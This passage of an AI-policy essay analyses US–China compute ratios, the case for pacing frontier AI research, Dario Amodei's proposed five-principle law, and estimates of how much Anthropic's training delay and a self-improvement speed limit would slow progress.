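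Parrack put the US lead in research at a few months and its lead in compute at about nine to one, or several years. Astral Codex Ten had put the compute ratio at ten to one, and the study Anthropic cited in May projected eleven to one if Washington tightened its controls.

More compute lets a lab run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but research speeds up less than proportionally because some work has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

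Under that rule, the American lab could match its counterpart's speed with about 29 percent (1/3.5) of its compute. Parrack suggested that American labs might instead use twice as much compute for research as Chinese labs do. That would take about 57 percent of the American lab's compute and leave 43 percent for safety, security and customers. The lab would still work about 1.4 times as fast as its rival.

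The United States could also use its extra compute to run more AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. China would have half a unit left to run AI for its economy and military, while the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. That is Parrack's figure, but it counts the research of only one American lab. If five American labs each spent half a unit, the country would have 6.5 units left, or 13 times as much as China. Parrack thought this would be enough to field several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

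Pacing might not delay American progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and steadier work might avoid some of those setbacks. Labs could also use the time to protect their models and research from theft, since China could quickly erase the American lead by stealing them.

One of three objections Parrack considered was that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. On Parrack's figures, the United States as a whole could match even half of China's compute with a small share of its own. A single American lab would find this harder. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which China runs a single national project, the leading American project would need half to two-thirds of its compute just to keep up. It could still slow down a little, but most of the spare American compute would be in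 other companies' data centers. Amodei's proposal for coordination among companies in democracies could help if the law allowed them to share research or compute.

Parrack also considered what would happen if export controls failed while the United States was slowing down. The table applies the square-root rule to a case in which China triples its compute and to the other cases.

| Situation | American lab's compute advantage | Research speed advantage |
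|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| American lab caps its research at twice its rival's compute | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| China pools its compute, as in the AI Futures scenario | 1.5–2 times | 1.2–1.4 times |
| China triples its compute through imports | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

In the last case the American lab could hardly slow down without losing ground. The best reply is that a cap on research is reversible, because American labs would still own their chips and could return to full speed if the government noticed in time that controls were beginning to fail. The calculation also shows why Amodei could consistently ask for both tighter controls and a slowdown in the same essay.

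The remaining objection was that the United States might lose its lead by accident. With a research speed of 1.9 times China's, an American lab that fell three months behind would gain about 0.9 months each month and catch up in a little over three months. But Parrack's figure of 1.9 is for labs with equally capable models. If China's better models were speeding up its research, the American lab would gain more slowly or not at all. A pacing policy would therefore need frequent, accurate estimates of Chinese progress and a decision in advance about when to speed up.

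This analysis supports the buildout on national-security grounds better than Anthropic's 2025 argument that the United States needed more data centers to move faster. On Parrack's reasoning, a country with far more compute than its rival can move more slowly without losing its lead, and new data centers preserve that advantage as China adds its own. Someone who cares mainly about safety could support the buildout for that reason.

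However, the United States already has the nine-to-one advantage the argument depends on, so Parrack's figures do not show that it urgently needs another 50 GW. Parrack's version of pacing also limits research but allows deployment to continue, so companies could still do a great deal of ordinary business. Most important, a new data center can speed up research just as easily as it can serve as a reserve. It helps the United States slow down without losing its lead only if companies do slow down, and competition among American labs makes that unlikely without a law.

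### The second essay

In his November essay, Amodei proposed such a law, built on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test frontier models.
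- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab has to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds if their safety and security have not improved to match.

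Amodei wanted a well-defined process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had made the same request in June, after the Commerce Department shut down access to its two strongest models. He also opposed broad preemption of state laws, which others had defended by citing China. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". In July 2025 Anthropic had shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws, but Amodei now thought states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law.

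Amodei was firmer on China. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argued the United States had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He endorsed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security export-control bills.

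Some people who thought Anthropic was too reckless also valued the American lead. In early December, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid switch to encryption that resists quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, wrote that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. Such a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems, which is one of the better reasons Anthropic gave for wanting it.

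Anthropic also took several steps on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Lotz reported that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused some model launches and began working with embedded evaluators. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

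### What the delay achieved

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI progress might unfold. The project estimated how much time Anthropic's steps and Amodei's proposed speed limit would gain.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks later | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
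| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay therefore gains only about 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length, because Anthropic postponed a single training run while other research continued. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and directly slows the use of AI to build AI. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thought the 2-to-3-day figure was slightly too low, and the estimate for the longer wait is based on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

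Amodei defended the delay as "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be right that it sets Anthropic back substantially even if Lifland is right that it benefits everyone else only a little. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the nearest competitor matters most, and Anthropic's nearest competitors are American. A company that slows down alone may give up much of its lead over them while barely delaying dangerous AI, which is a good argument for a law that slows all of these companies.

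Lifland also thought Amodei's overall plan was too weak. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland doubted that researchers were only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and thought they would need many years of slower progress. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he thought an agreement with China was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. The pause would gain time and show Beijing that the United States was serious.

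If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. He and Amodei both wanted to avoid a Chinese victory, and disagreed mainly about how long safety research would take and whether to risk part of the lead before China agreed to anything. A pause could persuade Beijing that Washington was sincere, but China might also use it to catch up. Given Parrack's compute figures, that risk looks more acceptable, at least for a short pause while export controls hold.

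### Compute purchases continued

The slowdown did not visibly extend to data centers. None of the steps Lotz, Constantin and Lifland describe involves buying less compute or delaying construction. Anthropic was still expanding its deal with SpaceX in October, after Amodei's first essay, and its disclosed commitments grew by another $5.5 billion in early November. Its long-term contracts left it little room to cut spending within a few months, but it could have stopped adding to them.

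Buying more compute is consistent with pacing as Parrack defines it, since a lab can cap its research and use the extra chips to serve customers or do safety work. It also made postponing a training run less costly for Anthropic, which was short of compute for its customers and could sell some of the capacity this freed. Pausing launches probably cost more, because customers could switch to a competitor's newer model.

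Anthropic also went ahead with its stock market listing, which Karpf had suggested a sufficiently worried company would postpone. It announced the training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late for the news to affect the price at which it sold them. The delay is evidence that Amodei would give up some speed for safety, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of the lost revenue, which would show how much it gave up.
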